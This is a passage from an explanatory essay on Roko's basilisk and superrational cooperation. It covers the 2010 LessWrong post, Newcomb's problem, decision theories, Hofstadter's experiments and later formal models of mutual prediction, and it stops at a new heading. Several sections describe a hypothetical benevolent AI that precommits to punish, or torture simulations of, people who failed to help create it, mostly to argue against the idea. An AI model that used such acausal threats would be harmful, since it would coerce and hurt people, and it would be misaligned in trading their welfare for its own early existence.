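# Superrational cooperation and mutual prediction in Roko's basilisk

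## What Roko's basilisk claims and where prediction enters

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people for not helping to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI is benevolent, and it punishes because the expectation of punishment would lead people living before it exists to build it sooner. Only someone who has thought about such an AI can expect anything from it, so the danger would fall on those who have heard the argument. The name refers to the basilisk of legend, which kills with a glance. The writer David Langford had also used the word in a 1988 story for an image that harms anyone who sees it.

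The AI does not yet exist when the human decides what to do. It sends no message and cannot change the past, so any influence it has must come from the human predicting it and from its predicting the human in turn. A threat that is meant to work only because the target foresees it is called acausal blackmail. According to *Roko's basilisk* (RationalWiki, 2021), an encyclopedia article hostile to LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong introduced the phrase on LessWrong shortly before Roko's post, in March of the same year.

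### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko later deleted everything he had written on LessWrong, and most people know the post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", from quotations. It followed a post from the previous day about donors to Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), and the guilt and domestic trouble that came with giving as much as they thought the cause deserved.

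The institute hoped for an AI whose goal would be humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), an idea that goes back to Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Such an AI would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", a phrase that LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* repeats, rather than follow their stated wishes. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI should do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and knew themselves perfectly. It should do this to whatever extent most of them would want the same things.

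Roko asked what an AI with this goal would do about the years before it existed. More than 150,000 people die every day, so an AI that could save them would want to have existed earlier, and donations might bring it about earlier. Roko therefore suggested that the AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival) but gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. People who had never heard of the problem would enjoy a world of plenty, while a large share of those who had tried to help, "say, the least generous half", would suffer. A donor could give more to be safe, but Roko thought the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who reasons like that, because the threat works on them. He called the arrangement unjust and unsurprisingly utilitarian.

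Roko meant this as an objection to the design. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, quotes an exchange that makes this clear. A commenter remarked that threats of torture were more likely to bring the institute a mob with pitchforks than more money. Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob, and that the designers should replace CEV with something that could not use negative incentives on people who reduce existential risk. Many retellings instead present the basilisk as a sort of Pascal's wager, a reason to fund the AI out of fear. Bensinger attributes this to a logical error, since someone who asserts "if we build this AI, it will torture people" may well be arguing that we shouldn't build it. He also notes that the sites which describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it as one.

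The "trick" in the title of Roko's post was a remedy for donors who were already worried. They would buy a lottery ticket with a firm commitment to give any winnings to AI research. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, some version of the buyer wins, and that version's gift would count as keeping the buyer's side of the bargain.

Yudkowsky replied angrily to Roko, deleted the post and its comments within four hours, and banned the subject from the site until October 2015. LessWrong's users generally rejected the argument. According to the LessWrong wiki entry hosted on the Alignment Forum (a sister site for technical AI safety research), the usual objection was that an AI that already exists gains nothing by spending resources to punish past decisions. Yudkowsky has written that he never thought Roko's scenario was correct, and that he removed the post in case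 some unknown variant of it was.

Outsiders drew a different conclusion, that people who forbid an idea must believe it. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* described LessWrong's users as "freaked out", and it is still a common mistake to think that they accepted the basilisk. Readers might discount Bensinger and the wiki as insiders, but RationalWiki, which is unsympathetic to the community, also grants that neither the site nor Yudkowsky advocated the basilisk as true. The idea did distress some people. Roko reported that one person at the institute had nightmares about it, and he later wrote that he wished he had never come across any of it. The anthropologist Beth Singler (2018), in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?*, writes of "uproar and anxiety" on the forum. When a 2016 survey asked LessWrong's readers and former readers whether they had ever felt any anxiety about the basilisk, 1,275 people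 (79.4%) said no, 142 (8.8%) said yes, and 189 (11.8%) said yes, but only because they worry about everything. These figures don't measure how many people believed the argument, because the respondents selected themselves and a person can feel anxious about an argument without accepting it.

### The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem

The idea that an AI could gain by punishing people for what they had already failed to do comes from two older puzzles about making decisions when someone else's behaviour is tied to one's own.

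The prisoner's dilemma is a game for two players who each either cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. With the payoffs that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used in 1983, it looks like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

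Defecting gets you 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So defecting is better whatever the other player does, yet two players who both reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3 each.

In Newcomb's problem, a single chooser faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the chooser would take that box alone. The contents of the boxes are now fixed.

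Decision theorists disagree about both cases. On causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best effects and treat whatever the act cannot influence as fixed. The million is either there or not, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in either case, so one should take both. The same reasoning leads to defection in the prisoner's dilemma, even against an exact copy of oneself. On evidential decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected outcome, counting what the act indicates as well as what it causes. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the chooser makes. Someone who takes only the opaque box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so one should take only the opaque box. With these sums, the same holds for any predictor that is right more than 50.05%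 of the time. Against an exact copy, an evidential player cooperates, because the copy will do the same and 3 is better than 1. Against a stranger whose choice has nothing to do with one's own, cooperating doesn't indicate that the stranger will cooperate, so the evidential player defects as well.

Roko relied on a third family, which LessWrong's writers call logical decision theories. It includes timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed, and updateless decision theory, which the cryptographer Wei Dai developed after it. On these theories, an agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. If a copy of me runs the same procedure, my choice also settles what the copy does, however far away it is in space or time. Agents who reason like this can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without enforcement, provided that each knows the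 other reasons the same way. This is closely related to what Hofstadter called superrationality, in which each player takes into account that the others reason the same way and will therefore reach the same choice. These theories were still unfinished in 2010. Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory left the formal statement of the algorithm for later, so Roko was drawing conclusions about a superintelligence from a sketch.

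### Alice and Bob

The Alignment Forum entry reduces the argument to two agents. Alice lives first and Bob lives later, perhaps long after she is dead. Bob is a program that produces things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that somebody will one day run it, so she can work out what he will do in either case before he exists. If she cares enough about the outcome, it seems that she has to leave him the money, even though he has never communicated with her.

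The outcome depends on how Bob makes decisions. If he follows causal decision theory, he won't waste resources on punishment, because by the time he runs, Alice has either left the money or not, and punishing her can't change that. Alice can see this in his code too, so she keeps her money. Now suppose he follows a logical decision theory. By modelling him correctly, Alice has in effect run a copy of Bob in her head. That copy made the same decision about punishing non-payers as Bob does, while Alice could still choose whether to pay. Bob can treat the two decisions as linked, as a player can when facing a copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, and a policy of punishing starts to look profitable.

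The case also resembles Newcomb's problem, with Bob as the chooser and Alice as the predictor. Alice in effect fills the box if she predicts that Bob would punish her for leaving it empty. But Bob can look inside the box before he acts, whereas Newcomb's chooser can't see into the opaque box. If Bob finds no money, he already knows that the threat has failed. Only a rather unusual agent would then carry it out anyway, leaving himself worse off, because that policy would have benefited him had Alice been the kind of person who pays.

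Alice also has Bob's source code, whereas no living person has the source code of any future superintelligence. Roko connected her situation to ours by claiming that people who had thought about the argument had a better chance of simulating the AI in their minds, and he concluded that the AI would single them out.

### What the argument needs

Laid out in order, the argument requires at least the following.

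1. **The AI will exist.** Some powerful AI or other is not enough. It has to have goals that favour its own early creation, a decision theory under which acausal threats make sense, and the means to punish.
2. **The human models its policy.** A person who never considers how the AI would treat those who failed to help gives it nothing to work on.
3. **The model is accurate.** The person expects punishment because the AI would in fact punish, and would not expect it otherwise. Somebody who got the fear from a blog post, and would have it whatever the AI was going to do, doesn't meet this condition.
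4. **The AI's choice depends on being modelled.** The AI has to regard its decision as bound up with what people predicted about it long before. Bob did so only when he followed a logical decision theory.
5. **Punishment pays.** The help that the threat brings in must be worth more than the punishing costs, and more than the harm done by people whom the threat turns into opponents.

If the people in question have died, Roko's AI would punish simulations of them. The argument then also requires that the AI can build a faithful simulation and that the original person cares what happens to it. RationalWiki adds several more conditions and points out that each one makes the whole scenario less probable. The arithmetic is correct, since five conditions that each have a 50% chance, given the previous ones, have about a 3% chance of all being met. But this would not have reassured Roko, who later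 put the probability at something like 1 in 500 and was still distressed because the harm he imagined was so large.

A better reason for doubt is that the conditions depend on one another. Suppose the human's model of the AI is inaccurate, so that people would have the same fears whether or not the AI was going to punish. The AI would then get the same amount of help either way and gain nothing by punishing. The failure of this one condition removes the AI's motive, and the size of the imagined harm can't make up for that, though it might make up for a low probability.

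The basilisk's threat works only if prediction runs in both directions. The human has to predict the AI, because otherwise the AI's policy cannot affect what the human does. The AI has to predict the human, or at least work out afterwards how that human thought, because it needs to know who had considered its policy and who would have given in to a threat. In a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, each player can predict the other by knowing itself. A human and a superintelligence are not copies, so one prediction can succeed while the other fails. For example, an AI might reconstruct a dead donor's reasoning completely and find that the donor had feared something quite unlike it.

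## Hofstadter's argument for superrational cooperation

Exact copies can predict each other because each knows itself. Douglas Hofstadter thought that strangers could do the same, as long as they were all rational and all knew it. He argued for this in his June 1983 column for *Scientific American*. He reprinted the column in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), with a postscript about a friend who would not accept the argument.

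Hofstadter named the idea and tested it on people, but others had reached the conclusion before him. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that rational players in a symmetric game should expect to choose alike, and the philosopher Lawrence Davis defended cooperation on similar grounds in 1977. J. V. Howard, who calls this the Rapoport argument, points out that it works only if a player can recognise the opponent as rational and very similar to himself. The argument for defecting doesn't require this, since defecting gives a better outcome against any opponent.

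### From one right answer to cooperation

Hofstadter's argument starts with several people who each have to choose between cooperating and defecting, with the payoffs given earlier. They play once, they can't communicate, and each wants only to get as much money as possible.

1. Reasoning alone decides what each player does. A valid argument is valid for everyone, so if there is a rational answer, it is the same for every player in the same position.
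2. All the players are in the same position and all of them are rational, so they all arrive at that answer.
3. It is therefore impossible that some cooperate while others defect. Either everyone cooperates or everyone defects.
4. Each player gets more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects, so the rational answer is to cooperate.

Hofstadter's players cooperate because each expects to end up richer that way, not out of kindness. He denied that individual and group rationality conflict among people who understand their joint situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a common view is that the puzzle shows such a conflict.

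To many people, "If I cooperate, everyone will" sounds like magic, as if a player had power over people in other cities. Hofstadter answered with an example of long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California both divide 507 by 13. Before she finishes, the girl can be confident that if she gets 39, the boy will too. She has no influence on him, but their answers will agree because they are doing the same calculation.

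He then imagined that the other players have already answered and that their answers are in sealed envelopes. A pupil who has written 49, then checks her working and corrects it to 39, will also revise her opinion of what is in the envelopes, without supposing that the numbers inside have changed. In the same way, a player who is inclined to defect but then decides to cooperate learns something about what the others wrote, perhaps a week ago. Hofstadter therefore claims no backward causation, and the order of choice doesn't matter in his account. Roko's argument depends on the order not mattering, because the human in it acts years before the AI exists.

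If Hofstadter is right, nobody can sensibly hope to be the only defector. He compares this hope to a problem about two concerts on the same evening. You want to hear the better one, and you would love your friend Jane to go to the other and tell you about it. Her report would be almost as good as being there because she has the same taste in music as you, but for the same reason she will choose the same concert as you. A player who defects in the hope that equally clever people will cooperate makes the same mistake.

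The players need common knowledge of rationality, which means that all of them are rational, all of them know it, all of them know that they all know it, and so on without end. Without it, rational players may still defect. Suppose Ann and Ben are both rational and Ann knows this, but Ben thinks Ann picks at random. Ben has no reason to expect her choice to match his, so he defects. Ann can work this out, and since Ben will defect whatever she does, she defects too. Now suppose Ben knows Ann is rational but wrongly believes that she thinks he picks at random. He expects her to defect for the same reason he did in the first case, so he defects again. A false belief one level further up would have the same effect.

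Hofstadter defined superrational thinkers recursively, as those who take into account that they belong to a group of superrational thinkers. The definition looks circular, and anyone who tried to work through the levels one at a time would never finish. Hofstadter thought players only need to notice that their situation is symmetric and that correct reasoning will therefore lead them all to the same choice.

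### The twenty friends

Hofstadter sent the problem to twenty friends by special delivery. Each had to telephone him the same day with a single letter, C or D, and a short explanation. The letter would count as that person's move against each of the other nineteen, and *Scientific American* would pay the winnings. He asked them not to consult anyone, and to try to win as much money as possible rather than more than the others.

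If everyone cooperated, each player would get 19 × $3 = $57. If everyone defected, each would get 19 × $1 = $19. More generally, if *k* of the other 19 players cooperate, a cooperator gets 3*k* dollars. A defector gets 5*k* dollars from the cooperators and 1 dollar from each of the remaining 19 − *k* players, or 4*k* + 19 dollars in all. Defecting therefore pays *k* + 19 dollars more than cooperating whatever the others do, and a lone defector would get $95.

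Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate. Instead, fourteen defected and six cooperated, so that the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15.

Most of the defectors whose reasons Hofstadter reports used the standard argument for defecting. David Policansky compared the choice to pressing one of two buttons when you know only that one of them pays more. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the decision. He wanted to cooperate but could not justify it, since nothing he did would affect the others' choices and he might as well treat them as fixed. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, known for showing that cooperation does well when the game is repeated, saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Martin Gardner, who wrote about mathematical puzzles, said the problem reminded him of Newcomb's problem, and defected with regret.

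None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter gives used his argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be tricked into buying the Brooklyn Bridge than trick someone else into buying it. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

Scott Buresh came closest to it. He assumed that the others were going through the same mental process as he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the group would cooperate. In effect he used his own mind to simulate the other nineteen, and his estimate was close to the 30% of the group who did cooperate. He then calculated that with six or seven cooperators he would get about three times as much by defecting, so he defected. Hofstadter objected that Buresh had left this last step out of the simulation.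 If the others resembled him, they would do the same calculation. Buresh had treated his wavering, but not his final decision, as evidence about the group, so he would have had reason to defect however many cooperators he predicted. Someone can therefore predict other people accurately by introspection and still have no reason to cooperate with them.

Hofstadter later wished that he had included a paragraph telling his friends that everyone was highly rational and should disregard guilt and morality. Without it, the trial doesn't show what superrational players would do, and twenty friends of one man are not a representative sample. The result still counts against using the argument among actual people, because clever people who knew that the others were clever and had the same letter did not all arrive at one answer. The six who cooperated would each have made $39 by defecting.

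### Dice and the Platonia dilemma

Morgan's coin raises a possibility that the four steps leave out. Players who reason alike might agree on a probability of cooperating, rather than on a move. Say that two players each cooperate with probability *p*. They both cooperate with probability *p*², for 3 each. You defect alone with probability *p*(1 − *p*), for 5, and cooperate alone with the same probability, for nothing. Both defect with probability (1 − *p*)², for 1 each. Your expected payoff is

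3*p*² + 5*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 3*p* − *p*².

The expected payoff keeps rising from $1 at *p* = 0 to $3 at *p* = 1, so superrational players cooperate with certainty. The answer depends on the payoffs, though. If a lone defector got $10 instead of $5, the expected payoff would be 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3. Players who each defected a third of the time would then average about $3.67, more than the $3 they get by always cooperating.

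Hofstadter invented the Platonia dilemma for the column. An eccentric trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, each of whom may send a telegram in reply. Only if exactly one telegram arrives does its sender get a billion dollars. The twenty can't find out who the others are, and the winner may not share the money. If they all send a telegram or all decide not to, nobody gets anything, so each of them needs dice to decide whether to send one.

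But the players can all throw the same kind of die. If each of *n* players sends a telegram with probability *p*, a given player wins with probability *p*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1), since that player must send one and the others must not. In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) find the maximum by setting the derivative to zero, which gives 1 − *p* = (*n* − 1)*p*, so *p* = 1/*n*. With twenty players, each should throw a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one chosen side comes up. The chance that exactly one person sends a telegram is then about 38%, and each player's chance of winning is just under 2%.

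On average, nineteen of the twenty players will get a bad roll. They may be tempted to send the telegram anyway, because holding back guarantees that they get nothing. Hofstadter replied that a player who would do this never decided to abide by the die in the first place. If it is rational for one player to ignore a bad roll, it is rational for all of them, and all twenty send telegrams. Bob, the program that punishes Alice after finding that she left no money, must likewise be able to stick to a policy that has stopped being useful to him.

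Hofstadter ended the column with a real lottery. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries, and readers could claim as many entries as they liked on one postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think about it seriously. In that case, each of them should have thrown a die with 6,667 sides and entered once if the right side came up, which would have produced one or two postcards and an expected prize of nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 postcards and letters arrived. Of these, 1,133 claimed a single entry, fourteen claimed a googolplex, and a few defined numbers so large that Hofstadter could not tell which was the largest, so the prize was practically zero. At least one reader, the cryptographer Hal Finney, played as the argument recommends, although he thought it was wrong. In *Superrationality*, Finney (2006) recalls that he made up a five-digit number, put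 his finger on a random page of a book of random numbers, and didn't enter because the numbers didn't match.

### Reverberant doubt

The friend in Hofstadter's postscript was Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialised in logic and insisted on defecting. While they argued, Wolf came up with another game. Twenty people from your school class sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If even one person pushes, those who didn't get nothing.

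In the prisoner's dilemma, players defect because they hope that the others will do something different. In Wolf's dilemma, players get $1,000 if nobody pushes the button and only $100 if they push it, so they push only because they fear that somebody else will. Even someone who rejects superrationality can choose not to push if they are confident enough that the others won't. Hofstadter found it obvious that nobody should push. Wolf said that he would push even if the other players were all logicians.

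Hofstadter explained this with what he called reverberant doubt. You begin by thinking that everyone should hold back. Then you realize that one of the twenty might waver, which makes you waver slightly. But if you are wavering, probably everyone is, which is much worse than one person wavering. Now it seems likely that somebody will push the button, so you had better push it too, and the others must be thinking the same. Hofstadter added that cleverer people would go through these stages faster, so a group of amiable slowpokes might do better than a group of logicians.

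With these payoffs, a tiny doubt shouldn't have this effect. Holding back is better than a certain $100 as long as the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10%. If each of them pushes independently with the same probability, that probability has to reach about 11.4% before you should push. If you give each of them a 1% chance of pushing, the chance that they all hold back is still about 83%, and holding back is worth $826 on average. Realising that the others have the same 1% doubt about you doesn't give them a reason to push either, so a clear-headed logician would have no reason to doubt them more. In larger groups, a smaller doubt is enough. With 200 players, pushing becomes the better choice when each person has about a 1.2% chance of pushing.

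### The fallacy of the twins

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls Hofstadter's kind of reasoning the fallacy of the twins. If two players were bound to make the same move, they would have to choose between both cooperating and both defecting, and they would cooperate. But they wouldn't be playing the prisoner's dilemma, in which either player can make either move whatever the other does. On this view, Hofstadter assumes what he had to show by considering only the outcomes where both players make the same move, which reduces the game to one player's decision. Binmore (2006) holds that in any game, a player can only look for the best reply to the strategies the others have chosen. In the prisoner's dilemma, that reply is always to defect.

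Finney makes the related point that even if rational players must choose alike, they do so when they all defect. Hofstadter then compares the two uniform outcomes as if a rational player could bring about either. But a rational player has already ruled out cooperating, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the others do, so uniform defection is the only possible outcome. Finney himself put more weight on the fact that economists had not taken up the idea in more than twenty years, and that Hofstadter couldn't persuade his own friends.

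The division example doesn't answer this objection. It shows that two people can reach the same answer without any contact, but the schoolgirl gets 39 by doing the division, and the answer would still be 39 if someone offered every pupil a prize for writing 49. Hofstadter's player instead chooses an answer by asking which one it would be best for everybody to give. Hofstadter and Binmore disagree about whether a rational person may do that.

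Defenders reply that the argument for defecting also has a hidden assumption. It compares cooperating with defecting while holding the other player's move fixed, which includes outcomes where the two players choose differently. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from an online forum, argues that players who know they reason alike also know that "I cooperate and the other player defects" won't happen. A comparison that relies on that outcome is therefore irrelevant, and Finney's reason for ruling out cooperation fails. The essay also concedes that perfect rationality may not be a coherent idea, and that a proper treatment would have to specify how much computing power each player has.

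The reply works well for two runs of the same program. The case stipulates that they will give the same output, so it is hardly a fallacy to assume this, though a causal decision theorist will still say that each run should defect. The reply works much less well for people who have nothing in common except being rational. Hofstadter needs their rationality to establish both that they choose alike and that they choose to cooperate, and it does not establish the second. He came close to admitting this when he wrote that the more convinced you are of your move, the more certain you should be that the others will make it too, whether you cooperate or defect. A convinced defector can then expect everyone to defect and see nothing in the outcome that contradicts this belief.

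Binmore's objection defeats the claim that rationality by itself requires cooperation. But a player with independent evidence that another player's choice will match their own can still use Hofstadter's comparison. That evidence would have to come from knowing how the other player actually reasons.

### What the formal versions add

Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality, as LessWrong's entry on the subject notes, and explained the idea through examples. Later work makes it clearer which assumption leads to which result.

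Tohmé and Viglizzo call an action superrationally justifiable if it gives every player the highest payoff, assuming they all choose the same action. They prove that every symmetric game has at least one such action. They then describe each player by a "type", a full specification of what the player believes about the others, including their beliefs. A player of superrational type is certain that everyone else has the same type and will take the same justifiable action.

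Certainty that the players are alike doesn't by itself lead to cooperation, because a player who is sure that the other will cooperate can get $5 by defecting. Tohmé and Viglizzo therefore add a rule that a player with a superrational type takes the action she expects from the others. If all the players have superrational types and follow the rule, and only one action is justifiable, they all take it. Tohmé and Viglizzo acknowledge that the rule is a constraint beyond maximising one's payoff, as Binmore's objection would suggest.

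The model also shows the limits of superrationality. If two actions are equally good, superrational players may choose different ones and get nothing. In other symmetric games, players do better by choosing differently, as with the concerts. Suppose that two players get 1 each for choosing differently and 0 for choosing alike. Superrational players can do no better than toss coins, which gives them ½ on average, while two players who managed to differ would get 1. If the game isn't symmetric, there may be no justifiable action. In one standard example, a couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet, so no shared choice is best for both. The basilisk isn't symmetric either, since the human decides whether to help and the AI decides whether to punish.

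The computer scientist Ghislain Fourny approaches asymmetric games by considering what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. Ordinary game theory assumes that the others would have made the same moves. The game theorists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass drop this assumption and require only that the others would still have been rational. On their weaker standard, a player should reject a move only if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of some other move. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating can bring 3 and defecting can bring as little as 1, so cooperating passes this test. Defecting also passes, because it can bring 5. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, proves that Hofstadter's solution passes in every symmetric game. Dropping the assumption that the other player's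 move is fixed therefore makes cooperation permissible, but making it the only rational choice requires something more.

Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, reaches this result with two much stronger assumptions. In every possible world, players are rational and predict each other correctly, so if one player had chosen differently, the others would have foreseen it. To find the solution, one calculates the highest payoff each player can guarantee, eliminates every outcome that gives any player less than that player's guaranteed payoff, and repeats with the remaining outcomes.

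In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting, which eliminates the two outcomes in which one player cooperates alone and gets 0. With those outcomes gone, cooperating guarantees 3, which eliminates mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation. The procedure doesn't depend on the players being in the same position, so it also applies to games like the following one, where the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

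| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| **Middle** | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Bottom is the row player's best move whatever the column player does, and the column player's best reply is Right, so ordinary game theory predicts Bottom and Right, which gives the row player 5 and the column player 6. Fourny's procedure starts with the payoff each player can guarantee, which is 5 for the row player with Bottom and 3 for the column player with Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: Top and Left, Bottom and Centre, and Bottom and Right. Among these, Top guarantees the row player 6 and Left guarantees the column player 8, so the solution is Top and Left, and both players do better than in the ordinary prediction. The row player would get 7 by switching to Bottom if the column player still chose Left,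 but she would have foreseen the switch and avoided Left, which would then give her nothing.

When such a solution exists, it is unique, and no other outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. In symmetric games it is the same as Hofstadter's. Binmore could object to perfect prediction just as he objects to identical choices, since it too removes outcomes that the rules of the game allow. But Fourny's version shows that players who can predict each other well enough can cooperate without being alike. Each prediction must match what the player does, and must be one that would have been different if the player had chosen differently.

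Even prediction of this kind doesn't always produce an answer. In a computer search of 12 million games with three moves for each player, about 9 million had a solution. One game without a solution is chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. In Fourny's version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve they get 2 each, and if they crash they get 0. By Hofstadter's reasoning, both should swerve. Fourny's procedure first eliminates the crash, because swerving guarantees at least 1. Going straight then guarantees 3, because the other driver swerves in the only remaining outcome with that move. This holds for both drivers, but no outcome gives 3 to both, so the procedure eliminates every outcome. A threat is more like chicken than like the prisoner's dilemma, since the one who threatens gains only if the other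 gives way, and perfect prediction on both sides doesn't determine which of them will give way.

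## How alike two players must be

Hofstadter's players are certain to choose alike, and Fourny's predict each other without error. Real players lack that certainty. To find how much they need, we can replace certainty with *p*, the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. At *p* = 1 you are playing against an exact copy, while at *p* = ½ your choice gives no information about the other player's.

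### The threshold for cooperating

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects while the other cooperates gets *T*, the temptation, and the cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. If both cooperate, each gets *R*, the reward. If both defect, each gets *P*, the punishment, which is unrelated to the punishment the basilisk threatens. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

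If you cooperate, the other player cooperates with probability *p*, so you can expect *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S*. If you defect, the other player defects with probability *p*, so you can expect *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*. Cooperating is better when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pP* + (1 − *p*)*T*,

and solving for *p* gives

*p* > (*T* − *S*) / (*T* − *S* + *R* − *P*).

With Hofstadter's payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, the threshold is 5/(5 + 2) = 5/7, or about 71%. If the players make the same choice 70% of the time, cooperating earns $2.10 on average and defecting earns $2.20. At 75%, cooperating earns $2.25 and defecting earns $2.00.

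The threshold for a prisoner's dilemma is always above 50%, because *T* − *S* is always greater than *R* − *P*. It approaches 100% when mutual cooperation is hardly better than mutual defection.

The same formula works for Newcomb's problem if we treat taking only the opaque box as cooperating and a correct prediction as a match. Then *T* = $1,001,000, *R* = $1,000,000, *P* = $1,000 and *S* = $0, and the threshold is 1,001,000/2,000,000, which agrees with the earlier figure of 50.05%.

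The two thresholds differ so much because of the money. Subtracting one half from the formula leaves

[(*T* − *R*) + (*P* − *S*)] / 2[(*T* − *S*) + (*R* − *P*)].

The top line is the sum of what you give up by cooperating in each of the two cases. In Newcomb's problem you give up $1,000 either way, which is tiny compared with the million at stake. In Hofstadter's game you give up $2 if the other player cooperates and $1 if they defect, while their cooperation is worth only $3 or $4 to you. If the transparent box held about $429,000 instead of $1,000, Newcomb's predictor would also have to be right 71% of the time.

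In these sums, the other player cooperates with probability *p* if you cooperate and 1 − *p* if you defect, so your choice counts as evidence about theirs. A causal decision theorist would use the same probability in both cases, and so would defect. Even someone who accepts this kind of evidence as a reason to act still has to show that *p* is above the threshold.

### Why resemblance may not be enough

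The matching probability has to hold whether you cooperate or defect, which is a stronger condition than the two players usually agreeing. Suppose 95% of people defect and everyone decides independently. Two strangers will then make the same choice about 90% of the time, well above the 71% threshold, but someone who cooperates will meet another cooperator only 5% of the time. Similarly, a program that always cooperates matches you every time if you cooperate and never if you defect, so you should defect against it.

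Buhler (2022), in *Appendix*, a companion to a post about when superrational players should cooperate, keeps the link between two players apart from mere coincidence. Alice thinks there is a probability *a* that her decision and Bob's are linked, in which case he does whatever she does. If they aren't linked, he cooperates with probability *g* regardless of her choice. With Hofstadter's payoffs, Alice should cooperate if

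*a* > (1 + *g*) / (3 + *g*).

So she needs to be at least 33% confident in the link if an unlinked Bob would certainly defect, and at least 50% confident if he would certainly cooperate. The second figure is higher because she could exploit an unlinked Bob who cooperates. If an unlinked Bob is equally likely to do either, she needs to be at least 3/7, or about 43%, confident. They would also match by luck in half of the remaining 4/7 of cases, so the matching probability is again 5/7.

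Buhler also shows that *g* sometimes doesn't matter. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, Alice's cooperation lowers her payoff by 1 and raises Bob's by 3, whatever Bob does. She should then cooperate if she is more than one-third confident in the link, regardless of what she thinks Bob would do without it.

For the decisions of two people who aren't copies to be linked, following the same decision theory isn't enough. They also need to form beliefs in similar ways and to have evidence that leads them to similar conclusions about each other. Buhler imagines two evidential decision theorists, John and Arif, who disagree about what a link requires. Arif thinks it takes more than a shared decision theory and doubts that he and John have the rest, so he sees no reason to cooperate, even if John does. If Alice is 70% confident that she and Bob meet each of the three requirements, given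 that they meet the previous ones, she is only 34% confident that their decisions are linked. That is barely enough for her to cooperate, and only if Bob would almost certainly defect without a link. At 80% each, she is 51% confident, which is enough whatever he would do without one.

Two people can meet nearly all of these conditions and still choose differently. Hofstadter's trial included Dorothy Denning and her husband Peter. She defected and he cooperated, and Hofstadter, who knew them both, had predicted the reverse. His view of human similarity allows for this. He supposed that everybody is "alike inside", but that people attach somewhat different weights to certain notions. When the considerations on each side are nearly balanced, a small difference in weights can lead two very similar people to opposite choices. This kind of similarity is still good for forecasting groups. Hofstadter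 asked whether seven replies, five of them for defecting, would justify predicting fourteen defectors out of twenty, and fourteen did defect.

Noticing the argument for cooperation may itself make a player unlike the others. If you decide to cooperate because you thought about matching probabilities, your decision is evidence about other people who have thought about them. It is much weaker evidence about people who go by habit or kindness, or who stopped at the standard argument for defecting, since they would have done the same whatever you concluded. In Buhler's terms, the probability of a link can't be much higher than the share of players who have noticed the argument and take it seriously. None of the cooperators whose reasons Hofstadter reports had used it, so a player persuaded by it would have been linked to hardly anyone. A superintelligent AI would presumably know the argument,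 but it might also know an objection that the human had missed, and then their reasoning would differ at the next step.

### What people do when they can't see the other's move

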